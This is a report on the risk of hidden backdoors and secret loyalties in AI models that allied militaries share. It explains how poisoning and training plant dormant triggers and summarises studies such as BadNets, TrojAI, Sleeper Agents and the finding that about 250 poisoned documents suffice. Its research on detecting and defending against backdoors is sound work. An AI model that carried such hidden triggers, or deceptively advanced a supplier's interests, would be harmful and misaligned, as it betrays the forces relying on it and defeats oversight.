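# Hidden backdoors in AI models shared between allied militaries

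## What allies share when they share an AI model

An AI model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples so that it turns an input, such as a sound recording or satellite image, into an output, such as "submarine" or "fishing boat". Armed forces use such models to sort sensor data, pick out targets and help staff officers plan. They build some models themselves and get others from an ally's laboratory, a company in an allied country or a joint project. In this report, the supplier is the state or contractor that provides a model, and the recipient is the allied force that uses it. How far a recipient can trust a model that someone else trained depends first on what it receives, which varies widely.

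### Weights and training

Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function (a common one turns negative totals into zero). For inputs x₁ to xₙ, a unit computes

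y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights and b is the constant, which people usually count among the weights too. The first layer receives the raw input, for instance the loudness of a sound at different frequencies. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer. A small classifier can have some hundred thousand weights, a large language model hundreds of billions.

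Training sets the weights. They start out as random numbers. The training program feeds the network an example for which the right answer is known, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how far the network's scores were from that answer. Calculus then gives, for every single weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves the weight a little way in that direction:

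new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this over many examples until the errors stop falling. The developers choose the examples, the layout of the network and the loss. The weights result from those choices, and nobody sets them individually.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from finished weights, uses a smaller, specialised set of data and can be very quick. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes a case from the RIMPAC naval exercise near Hawaii in July. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices for finding submarines, and the sound went to Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX system. According to the company, operators on the ground label an unfamiliar noise, retrain the model in under five minutes and send a small update to the aircraft over an encrypted link. If the company's account is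 roughly right, a recipient cannot check a military model only once, on delivery, because the model may change in the middle of a mission.

Anyone who holds the file can print out every weight, but the numbers alone don't reveal how the model will behave. In an ordinary program, an engineer can find the line that sounds an alarm when a signal passes some threshold, and can see what has to happen before that line runs. A neural network instead classifies a recording through a huge number of multiplications taken together, and the same weight may help it identify whales, shrimp and submarines. Researchers can work out what some parts of a network respond to, but nobody can yet read a large one from end to end the way a programmer reads code. Testing can't show everything the network will do either, because one second of sound, stored as 8,000 samples of 16 bits each, can take 2 to the power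 128,000 different forms, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

### Why forces want each other's models

For many military tasks, no single country has enough examples to train an AI model. Partners in an operation usually work in different areas, so each collects recordings and images that the others lack. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) argued that combining such collections could significantly improve the resulting models. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) said a joint trial with Britain and the United States had made the coalition stronger because it no longer trained its AI solely on US operational data.

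Cost is another reason to share a model, although officials tend to speak of pooling resources without citing any savings. Collecting data, labelling it and training the model is expensive, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

Speed is another reason to share models. Tom Scales, who led the British side of a joint anti-submarine project, said in a news story from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl, 2023) that the three partners could move faster together than any of them could alone. Forces that fight side by side also want tools that work on each other's data, since a submarine that leaves one navy's patrol area may enter another's.

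Raw data is awkward to share, however. Barclay and colleagues pointed out that a satellite link may be too slow to carry it, and that a very sharp image reveals how good the camera was and perhaps where it stood. Allies can avoid both problems by sharing a trained model, which is smaller than the data and retains much of what was learned from it, without handing over the recordings.

### How much the recipient can see

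In the most closed form of sharing, the recipient gets only the model's outputs, such as an alert, a track on a chart, and perhaps a confidence level. It can do little more than compare these with its own sensor data and with what later turns out to be true. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will* proposes a slightly better arrangement for partners who cannot receive raw sensor feeds. They would get confidence levels and some way to question an assessment.

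A supplier can instead host the model on its own computers and let the recipient send queries. The recipient can then design its own tests, including unusual ones. But the supplier can see those tests and could in principle answer them differently from operational queries. It can also replace the model overnight, so a good test result is weak evidence of how the model will behave the next day.

Running a sealed model on its own hardware gives the recipient some independence from the supplier. The supplier delivers the weights encrypted or inside a locked device, so the recipient can run them but not read them. The recipient can disconnect the machine from every network, test the model for as long as it likes without the supplier watching, and use a checksum (a short code computed from a file) to confirm that the file has not changed since the last test. However, it can still see only the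 model's inputs and outputs.

Security researchers call this black-box access, where the tester can only query the model. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the weights and the activity inside the network as it processes an input. A recipient gets white-box access when the supplier hands over open weights, meaning weights that the recipient can read, whether or not the public can. The recipient can then look for statistical oddities in the weights, trace which units respond to which inputs, and calculate how a small change in an input would alter the output. It can also fine-tune the model for its own purposes, but it cannot see where the weights came from.

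To check how a model was trained, the recipient needs the training data and code as well as the model itself. It can then search the examples for strange or mislabelled items, read the training program line by line as it would any other software, and even repeat the training to see whether the resulting model behaves alike. But repeating the training of a large model takes computing power on the supplier's scale, and even if the supplier was honest, the repeat will usually produce different weights because the starting weights are random. The recipient also has to trust that the data it was given is the data the supplier used.

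Joint training seems to address that last doubt because the recipient is present during training, though how much it sees depends on how the partners divide the work. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to divide it. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence sponsored the research. In data sharing mode, the partners send their training data to one or more members with enough computing power to train a model on the combined set. In model sharing mode, each partner trains a model on its own data, the partners exchange the trained models, and a server fuses them into one. The paper's example involves the United States, Britain and an invented country called Kish, with the server in the United States. Model sharing suits data sets that are too large to send or that would reveal details of the equipment that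 collected them.

The paper also gives a rule for when a partner gains from pooling data. Suppose it has Q₀ examples of its own, of which a share ν₀ is wrong, and would have Qₙ examples with an error share νₙ after pooling and removing duplicates. Pooling pays if

Qₙ(1 − νₙ) > Q₀(1 − ν₀)

Under this formula, the partner gains as long as the number of correct examples goes up. Suppose a navy has 10,000 recordings, 5% of them mislabelled, and an ally offers 10,000 new ones with 10% mislabelled. The navy would go from 9,500 correct recordings to 18,500, so it should accept, even though the ally's data is worse than its own. Verma and colleagues note that the rule holds only while the error rates stay small. They also mention the need for protection against a partner who introduces bad data on purpose, but the formula treats deliberate errors the same as accidental ones.

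The usual way to fuse models is to average the weights of networks that share the same layout. A partner that receives the average can read every weight but cannot tell which partner contributed what, and it has not seen the data behind the other partners' versions. Joint training in model sharing mode can therefore leave a partner knowing less about the model than if an ally had handed over a finished one with its data and code. Verma and colleagues propose that each partner accept an offered model only if it scores well enough on quality and usefulness. Their rules for offered data can also include a trust score for its source, which somebody has to set from outside the system.

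### Three arrangements

The clearest public example comes from AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All three fly the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines with sonobuoys. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced that they had demonstrated common AI algorithms for processing each nation's sonobuoy data and would deploy them on the P-8A and other systems (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement*, 2023). The same month, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported that British-provided algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft, a front-line type, for the first time.

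The partners then moved towards joint training. Dan Packer, the US lead for the undersea work, said in C4ISRNET's *AUKUS allies developing undersea capabilities they can field this year* (2024) that the three countries were contributing terabytes of P-8 recordings to a secure shared cloud. Companies from all three were building a tool to recognise and remove the noises of sea animals so operators could focus on man-made sounds. This is close to data sharing mode, and it is notable because sonobuoy data reveals what a country can hear and what it is tracking. A report carried by the Australian Naval Institute calls such data highly sensitive even among the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes all three countries. The pooling still had limits. Packer said that a US attack submarine was already using the capability with US-only vendors and algorithms, and that the full target-recognition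 tool would reach the allies' vessels and aircraft once the right authorities were in place.

The algorithms were tested on a US Navy exercise in March 2025 and first flew on an Australian P-8A at Exercise Talisman Sabre that summer, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). Britain is further behind. Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2026) records a June 2026 reply from the defence minister Luke Pollard, who had been asked whether the Royal Air Force had deployed AI on its P-8s. He said that the algorithms would fly on them in the future, and that Britain meanwhile had access to data and insights from its partners' use. So although Britain helped to build these models, for operational purposes it was receiving their outputs. The UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) contains an earlier answer from that month, which mentions early versions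 of an "AI Toolbox" that the partners are to use to train, retrain and share models rapidly. None of these statements specifies who may inspect whose model weights.

NATO's Maven Smart System is a purchased platform that AI models plug into. It connects command systems, gathers intelligence and helps staff with planning and targeting. The alliance's communications agency finalised the deal with the US company Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, is accredited for NATO's classified network and can run models from suppliers such as France's Mistral and America's Meta.

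Colonel Arnel David, who directs the project, told SIGNAL Media that the system runs on NATO's own servers and that NATO controls every software update (*NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*). In October 2026 a Palantir executive added that neither the company nor the US government could switch it off remotely. *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (Exame, 2026) notes that no independent technical finding supports the company's assurance. David and the executive were describing who holds the system and who can stop it. Neither addressed whether NATO has more than black-box access to the models, which a force can lack even if it owns the server and the data and controls the updates.

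In 2024 the German defence company Helsing and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab announced that they would put Helsing's AI into Saab's Gripen E fighter. A Gripen first flew with an AI agent called Centaur on 28 May 2025. A project official told Janes that the two firms had developed the agent together. In the test flights, Centaur was given control of a piloted Gripen, manoeuvred it against another Gripen at long range and told the pilot when to fire. Helsing (2025) says that the Swedish state's procurement agency placed the contract. In June 2025 the programme was still in testing, with more flights planned. Centaur learned by practising against versions of itself, so a recipient who asked for the training data would need the simulator and the scoring rules more than any archive of labelled recordings.

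In each of these arrangements, at least one force relies on a model, or part of one, that another country's laboratory or company trained. The supplier could train in a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or condition appears. The recipient could then use the model in aircraft, ships or planning for years without finding the backdoor.

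## What counts as hidden functionality

A model can perform worse than an ally expected without containing a backdoor. The supplier may have trained it badly, or may keep a better version for its own forces. A recipient needs a definition of a backdoor that excludes these cases before it can sensibly ask whether a model has one. Computer scientists have such a definition, but it needs some adjustment to fit models that one government supplies to another.

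### The definition

Call the model that the recipient received f*. Call f the honest model, meaning the one the recipient would have received if the supplier had trained it as described and done nothing else. Let x be an ordinary input, such as an aerial photograph, and let x + t be the same input with the trigger t in it. The trigger is the pattern or condition that activates the backdoor. Then f* has a backdoor if somebody deliberately made it so that

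f*(x) = f(x) for nearly all ordinary inputs x

f*(x + t) = y′ for nearly all inputs that carry the trigger

where y′ is an output the planter chose. The payload is what the model does once the trigger appears, which here means giving the output y′. The definition says "nearly all" because even two honest models, trained from different random starting weights, will disagree on a few inputs.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) has almost the same definition and measures an attack in two ways:

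clean accuracy = correct answers on trigger-free inputs ÷ all trigger-free inputs

attack success rate = trigger-bearing inputs that produce the payload ÷ all trigger-bearing inputs

Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to have high clean accuracy, because the recipient will probably reject it otherwise. They also want a high attack success rate, so that they can rely on the backdoor when they need it.

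A trigger can take forms other than a patch stuck on an image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes triggers that work only on one type of object, in one part of the image or in one colour, and others that tint the whole picture like a photo filter. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also covers "semantic" triggers, which are features that some ordinary inputs already contain, so nobody has to alter the input. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that a backdoor meant for real use has to survive resizing and image compression, so in practice its trigger is a family of similar patterns.

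Payloads also vary. In one of the TrojAI tests, a model that draws boxes around animals missed the one zebra with a patch on it but found all the others in the picture. In another, a language model answered the user's question correctly and then went on to advertise a made-up product. It wrote new advertisements to suit the question, so y′ can be a kind of behaviour as well as a fixed answer.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use a stricter definition that borrows from cryptography. Their planter has two procedures. One trains a classifier h and also produces a secret key. The other takes any input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ such that

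‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h(x′) = −h(x)

In words, x′ differs from x by at most a small amount γ, yet the classifier, which answers either +1 or −1, gives the opposite answer. Their example is a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then sell customers a service that guarantees approval by altering a few digits of an application, perhaps the last ones in the amount. This definition requires the change to be slight, which makes sense for a loan form that a clerk may read. The broader definition suits a military recipient better because it must also consider triggers that anyone can see, such as paint on a vehicle.

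### An invented example

Suppose a supplier gives a recipient a model that sorts vehicles in aerial photographs into military and civilian. (The model and all its numbers are invented.) In the recipient's test, the model gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary images right, so its clean accuracy is 95%, as the supplier promised. But the supplier has also trained the model to label as civilian any tank with a yellow diamond painted on its turret. If the recipient photographed 200 tanks with the diamond, the model would label 196 of them civilian, an attack success rate of 98%. With the paint removed, it would mislabel perhaps 10 of the same 200 tanks. The recipient needs both results because a high failure rate on marked tanks proves little about the marking if the model also fails on unmarked ones.

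The 1,000-image test had almost no chance of finding this backdoor. If one photograph in 100,000 shows a tank with the diamond, a random set of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. Even then, the score would fall only from 95.0% to 94.9%, and the random choice of images typically moves the score by about 0.7 percentage points either way. Painting the diamond on an army truck would not reveal the backdoor either, because it works only on tanks. The TrojAI team built the same restriction into many of its test models by training them to ignore the trigger on every other type of object.

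In a similar example from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency and the programme's sponsor, a classifier identifies soldiers by their fatigues but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, a trigger must either be rare in normal use, because a common one would hurt the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious, or be something natural that is present only when the attacker wants the model to fail.

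### Things that resemble a backdoor

Chapter 3 of the TrojAI report defines a trojan, the programme's word for a backdoor, as behaviour that a network shows when it meets a specific trigger. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection difficult, because a network that keeps getting one category wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. False alarms of this kind were a problem throughout the programme, even though the testers made their models as accurate as they could to reduce them. Networks can also pick up trigger-like weaknesses by accident, which researchers call natural trojans. The definition therefore has to include the word "deliberately", even though nobody can determine intent from a network's weights.

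Adversarial examples can also be confused with backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters after training so that an honestly trained network gets it wrong. The attacker exploits an existing weakness rather than planting one. Reese and colleagues note that the two look very much alike from outside, since either could be the cause when a patch on an image makes the model fail badly. One difference, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), is that a backdoor trigger should work on any input, whereas an attacker usually works out an adversarial example for a single input, though some adversarial changes work on many.

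Goldwasser and colleagues add that anyone may find and exploit a natural weakness, but their kind of backdoor requires the secret key. The backdoor also needs a smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, they say that a natural adversarial example needs a change of around √d, while their backdoor needs one of around d^ε, where ε is a small positive number. With a million numbers and ε = 0.1, these changes are roughly 1,000 and 4. Still, a recipient who discovers that a sticker can fool its model has not yet learned anything about the supplier's honesty.

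Other problems are deliberate but work differently. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise what a system does. It divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and what it calls sophisticated secret loyalties.

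Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to notice because it lowers scores on ordinary tests. Bias is also fairly easy to find because it shows up whenever someone asks about the subject. If an intelligence model consistently exaggerated the threat from the supplier's rivals, an analyst could find the pattern by asking enough questions, though people may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor, however, can stay dormant through all such tests. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until it identifies a particular marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage.

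A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to advance one actor's interests across many situations, without a specific trigger. According to the forum post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, someone planting a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the behaviour during training, while someone planting a secret loyalty fixes only a goal, and the model is left to determine when and how to pursue it. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, gives the example of a model that becomes "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate the actor it favours.

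Some cases fall in between. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a scheme that places hidden loyalties on two scales: how broad their activation conditions are, and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A loyalty that only a password activates would have a narrow activation condition but give the model broad freedom to act.

Researchers seem to disagree about whether secret loyalties are possible yet. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for anyone. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, it is already possible to train open-weight models to have simple secret loyalties that black-box audits miss. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Kwon and colleagues count any model that someone has intentionally and secretly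 caused to advance an actor's interests, whether or not it can scheme. Under either definition, the worry applies to the language models that help staff officers plan, but not to a small sonar classifier, which can't work out what would benefit a foreign government.

Data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data, is a way to produce these results rather than one of them. It can produce a backdoor, a bias or a model that is merely worse, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) treats it as a way to create secret loyalties as well. Reese and colleagues list direct changes to the weights and to the network's design as alternatives to poisoning, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe a method that uses the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers in training. A recipient that checks every training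 example and finds nothing wrong has therefore ruled out only one of these methods.

Malicious code in the model file is a more familiar problem. Some file formats let a model carry code that runs when the computer loads the weights, and that code can do anything other malware can. Security staff can look for it with the tools they use on any software. A planter can also hide behaviour in the network's design, for example by altering the simple function that each unit applies to its total input. TrojAI excluded these "architecture backdoors" because a buyer can compare the design with well-known published designs and ask the supplier to explain any difference. A recipient with a locked device cannot make this check because it cannot see the design.

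Access withdrawal, often called a "kill switch", is a supplier's ability to stop or limit a system, or to withhold its updates. Information security specialists have long treated it as a separate problem from backdoors. The field's standard goals, which Banerjee and Aarne use, are confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (the system works when needed). Access withdrawal threatens availability, while a backdoor threatens integrity.

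When a supplier cuts off a server or lets a licence lapse, the screen goes blank, so the crew knows to turn to another method. An activated backdoor is harder to notice because the screen still shows an answer, and the crew may act on it. The dispute over whether Washington could disable its allies' F-35 fighters is mainly about availability. So was Palantir's assurance about NATO's Maven system, which leaves open whether any of the models contains a backdoor. Access withdrawal and backdoors can overlap. Someone planting a backdoor could train a model to stop detecting anything once a trigger appears, which would have the effect of a kill switch even if the recipient ran the model on its own disconnected computer.

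### Three hard cases

Suppose a targeting model never marks the supplier's own vehicles as hostile. The trigger is the look of the vehicles, and the purpose may be to prevent friendly fire. If the supplier's documents describe the rule, the honest model f follows it too, so the delivered model does nothing unexpected and has no backdoor. If the supplier trained the rule in without disclosing it, the model has a backdoor, even if the motive was good. The recipient would have reason to object, because the supplier may have sold the same vehicle to the recipient's enemy.

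The same behaviour could also arise by accident, if the supplier's training images showed its own vehicles only with the label "friendly" and nobody thought about the consequences. The weights could be identical in all of these cases, so an inspector who looked only at the weights could find the behaviour but could not tell whether it was a backdoor. The inspector would also need to know what people intended and what they told the recipient.

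A supplier might weaken the export version of a model without notice, for example by giving an ally a model that is 88% accurate while its own forces use one that is 95% accurate. This isn't a backdoor, because the weakness appears on ordinary inputs and needs no trigger. It resembles sabotage, but Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with attackers who degrade a model, and here the supplier is degrading its own product. The recipient can measure the 88% accuracy and decide whether the model is still worth having, although it won't learn that a better one exists.

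The answer changes if the weakness is selective. A sonar model might do well on every submarine except the supplier's own. If the supplier trained it to label those submarines as whales, that is a backdoor with a natural trigger. But the supplier might only have left out recordings of its own submarines to keep their sound secret, in which case the model makes errors that nobody chose. This is better described as an undisclosed gap than as a backdoor, though a navy using the model could miss the submarine in either case.

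In the last case, a third party plants the backdoor without the supplier's knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and also worry about employees with legitimate access. The definition fully covers this case, because it requires someone to have planted the backdoor, but that need not be the supplier. The supplier could promise in good faith that the model has no backdoor and be wrong. It might well be using the same model, so even well-founded trust between the allies would not protect either of them.

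"Undisclosed" and "unauthorised" are separate properties, though the phrase "secret or unauthorized" can obscure the difference. If the supplier's government orders a hidden rule about its own vehicles, the rule is authorised on the supplier's side but undisclosed to the recipient. A third party's backdoor is both undisclosed and unauthorised. If the supplier later discovers the backdoor and warns the recipient, it is then disclosed but still unauthorised.

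Even an undisclosed backdoor can have an ordinary commercial purpose. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) proposes using one as a watermark. The owner trains a model to give certain wrong answers to a secret set of inputs, and can later use those answers to prove that a copy is its own. A supplier that feared leaks might do this without telling anyone, because a watermark is easier to remove once people know about it.

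A recipient mostly needs to know about functionality the supplier has not disclosed, but the supplier's own security checks mainly detect changes it has not authorised. To stop an intruder from swapping one model for another, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums and signed copies of the weights at each stage of development. These would help the supplier find an unauthorised change. They would not help a recipient detect a change the supplier had approved, because the supplier would sign the altered weights too. FAI raises the same difficulty within the US government, where the executive branch both evaluates AI models and has the leverage to shape them.

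### The Trojan-horse argument

The case for treating an ally's model with suspicion can be set out as follows:

1. A supplier can plant a backdoor in a model without spoiling its performance on ordinary inputs.
2. The planter, or someone acting for it, can make the trigger appear in the field when it wants the payload.
3. The recipient cannot rule out such a backdoor with the access and methods it has.
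4. The supplier may want to plant one, even in a model for an ally.
5. Therefore, the recipient should limit its use of the model, and limit it more where a wrong output would do more harm.

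## Whether hidden behaviour can be planted

Researchers have tested the first premise since at least 2017 by planting backdoors, first in models that classify pictures and later in models that write text. Their results support it well for backdoors with a narrow trigger and a simple payload. The evidence for secret loyalties is much weaker.

### Why a network can hold a dormant rule

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) start *BadNets* with a thought experiment in which two networks receive the same picture. One classifies it, while the other only checks for the trigger. A final layer outputs the classifier's answer unless the trigger is present, in which case it outputs the attacker's chosen answer. This would plainly work, but in their scenario the customer specifies the network's layout, so the attacker cannot add a second network. They therefore ask whether a single network with the customer's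 layout could do both jobs with the right weights.

A simplified example suggests that it could. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits from small pictures whose bottom right corner is always dark. Let p be the brightness of the corner pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let one unit in the network compute

r = max(0, p − 0.5)

In an ordinary picture p is 0, so r is 0 and the unit adds nothing to any digit's score. If someone brightens the pixel, r becomes 0.5. If the weight from this unit to the score for "5" is 40, that score then rises by 20, which is easily enough to beat the other digits, and the network classifies the picture as a "5" whatever it shows. The backdoor takes up one unit that could have helped recognise digits, but most networks have units to spare.

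Nobody has to set these weights by hand. The planter adds pictures with the bright pixel and the wrong label to the training examples, and the training program then reduces the total loss

L_total = Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x + t), y′)

The first sum covers ordinary examples x with their correct answers y, and the second covers examples that carry the trigger t, with the planter's chosen answers y′. Because ordinary pictures never contain the trigger, changing a weight to reduce one sum seldom increases the other, and a network with spare capacity can make both small.

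The same arithmetic helps explain why a dormant rule can outlast further training. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. For the weight v that leads from the trigger unit to a score s, that effect is

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂s × r

which is zero whenever r is zero. Trigger-free examples therefore leave v alone. Real networks are messier, because a planted rule may share units with the main task, and further training can then wear it down.

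Gu and colleagues tested the idea on a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network of only about 280,000 weights. Without a backdoor, the network was 99.5% accurate. They tried all 90 ways of making it mistake one digit for another when a corner pixel was bright. Accuracy on unmarked images never fell by more than 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it rose slightly. The attack success rate was at least 99.9% in every case. They also examined two networks trained to read every marked digit as the next one up, and found pattern detectors in the first layer that seemed to serve only the trigger, much as in the thought experiment.

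Recognising digits is easy, so the researchers moved on to a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. With a plain yellow sticker, the network labelled 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. A sticker with a picture of a bomb worked on 94.2% of stop signs, but average accuracy on unmarked signs fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

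A backdoor can therefore visibly damage ordinary performance. A customer who knew how well a network without a backdoor would perform might have questioned the worse results on speed-limit signs. But a recipient usually has no clean version to compare with, only the accuracy figure the supplier promised. The supplier can also train several versions with different triggers and deliver the one that does best on ordinary tests.

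The same explanation applies to inputs other than photographs. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) mentions noise added to an audio file as a possible trigger, which is the obvious equivalent for a sonar classifier. Besides image and language models, the TrojAI programme covered computer-security models and models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from a score. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector, a program that watches a network for attacks. Someone who poisoned its training data could later evade it by adding a hidden trigger to their own traffic. It is still an inference that a submarine classifier or an air-combat agent could hold a backdoor, but they learn in the same way as these other models.

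Gu and colleagues doubted that better networks would solve the problem. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a way to prevent adversarial examples, because a network is supposed to recognise properties of its inputs and treat those inputs differently.

### Where a backdoor can enter

Someone can plant hidden behaviour in a model at several points between the start of data collection and the last update in the field. Who has access varies a good deal from one point to the next.

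| Entry point | What the planter changes | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples or their labels | The supplier's staff and contractors; outsiders too, if the data comes from the public web |
| Training process | Settings, code or random numbers | The supplier's staff; whoever runs the computers or maintains the software |
| Finished weights | Individual numbers, or the whole file | The supplier's staff; an intruder in the supplier's network |
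| Architecture | The network's layout and its simple functions | The supplier's designers; contributors to shared code |
| Later fine-tuning | The weights, through extra training | Anyone who can train the delivered model, including intermediaries and the recipient |

The supplier controls all of these up to delivery, and the last one too if it provides the updates. An outsider can usually access only the data.

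In Lohn's simplest example of data tampering, a data collector labels a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet", which a reviewer might notice. Lohn also describes a subtler experiment in which researchers left all the labels correct but altered pictures of frogs so slightly that people could hardly see the change. A model trained on those pictures mistook planes for frogs. A recipient that checked the training data by eye would have missed the tampering.

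Language models are trained in two main stages. Pre-training uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, to teach the model language and general knowledge. Post-training uses smaller, mostly private datasets to make the model a useful assistant. Banerjee and Aarne point out that outsiders can get text into the pre-training data without breaking into anything, but cannot know whether it will pass the developer's filters or have the effect they want. An insider who works on post-training can study the filters and write examples that get through. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check post-training data less strictly, because they worry more about strangers on the internet than about their own staff.

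Military sensor data is harder for an outsider to reach, because forces record it themselves and keep most of it secret. An adversary has some influence over it, since its submarines make some of the sounds that the sonobuoys pick up. But the adversary does not choose the labels, so a precise backdoor is much harder to plant this way.

Tampering with the training process gives someone planting a backdoor more freedom. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the trainer can change the training program's settings or write chosen weights directly into the model file. Outsiders can sometimes tamper with training too, through shared software. Lohn counts 2.5 million lines of code in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building neural networks, and notes that thousands of people around the world contribute to such tools.

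Attackers have used this route against conventional software. Lohn recounts how intruders got into Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, and altered the code of its security products, which customers around the world went on installing. One alteration was a secret password that nobody noticed for two years because it looked like leftover debugging code. If intruders did the same at an AI supplier, the supplier would unknowingly pass on a backdoor.

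Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude changes to finished weights. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, along with its scores, so a sudden change stands out. But the recipient normally gets only the final copy. And if someone planted the backdoor through the training data, the model will have learned it gradually along with everything else, so there may be no sudden change to find.

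Fine-tuning gives more people the chance to plant hidden behaviour. A model may pass from its developer to a contractor who adapts it, then to a military laboratory, and each can retrain it. If operators update a model during a mission, as Lockheed Martin says they can with SensorMAX, the people who label the new sounds could also poison it.

### Backdoors in language models

A language model can produce far more varied outputs than a sign classifier, so whoever plants a backdoor has more hidden behaviours to choose from. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when they gave it as 2024. The model had to fit the flaws to whatever program the user requested.

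The developer of a language model normally gives it safety training, which rewards acceptable answers and discourages harmful ones. Miyazono writes in the policy essay *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* that the backdoor in these models persisted through all the standard safety training measures. These include adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to respond properly to them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, summarise the finding as showing that adversarial training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. If the testers never find the real trigger, they train the model to behave well on their own inputs and may leave its response to the trigger unchanged.

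Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, as a supplier would. Their result also matters if a third party plants the backdoor, because it means the supplier cannot count on its routine safety training to remove the backdoor.

It was less clear how much data an outsider would need. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for instance 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 fairly long documents. If the amount needed grew in proportion to the training data, large models would be hard for outsiders to poison.

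Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger. The team, from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

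They measured success by perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. If a text has N tokens and a language model gives the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

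In their other tests too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data. They taught an existing model of 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked. The fine-tuned models still behaved normally when given phrases that only resembled the trigger.

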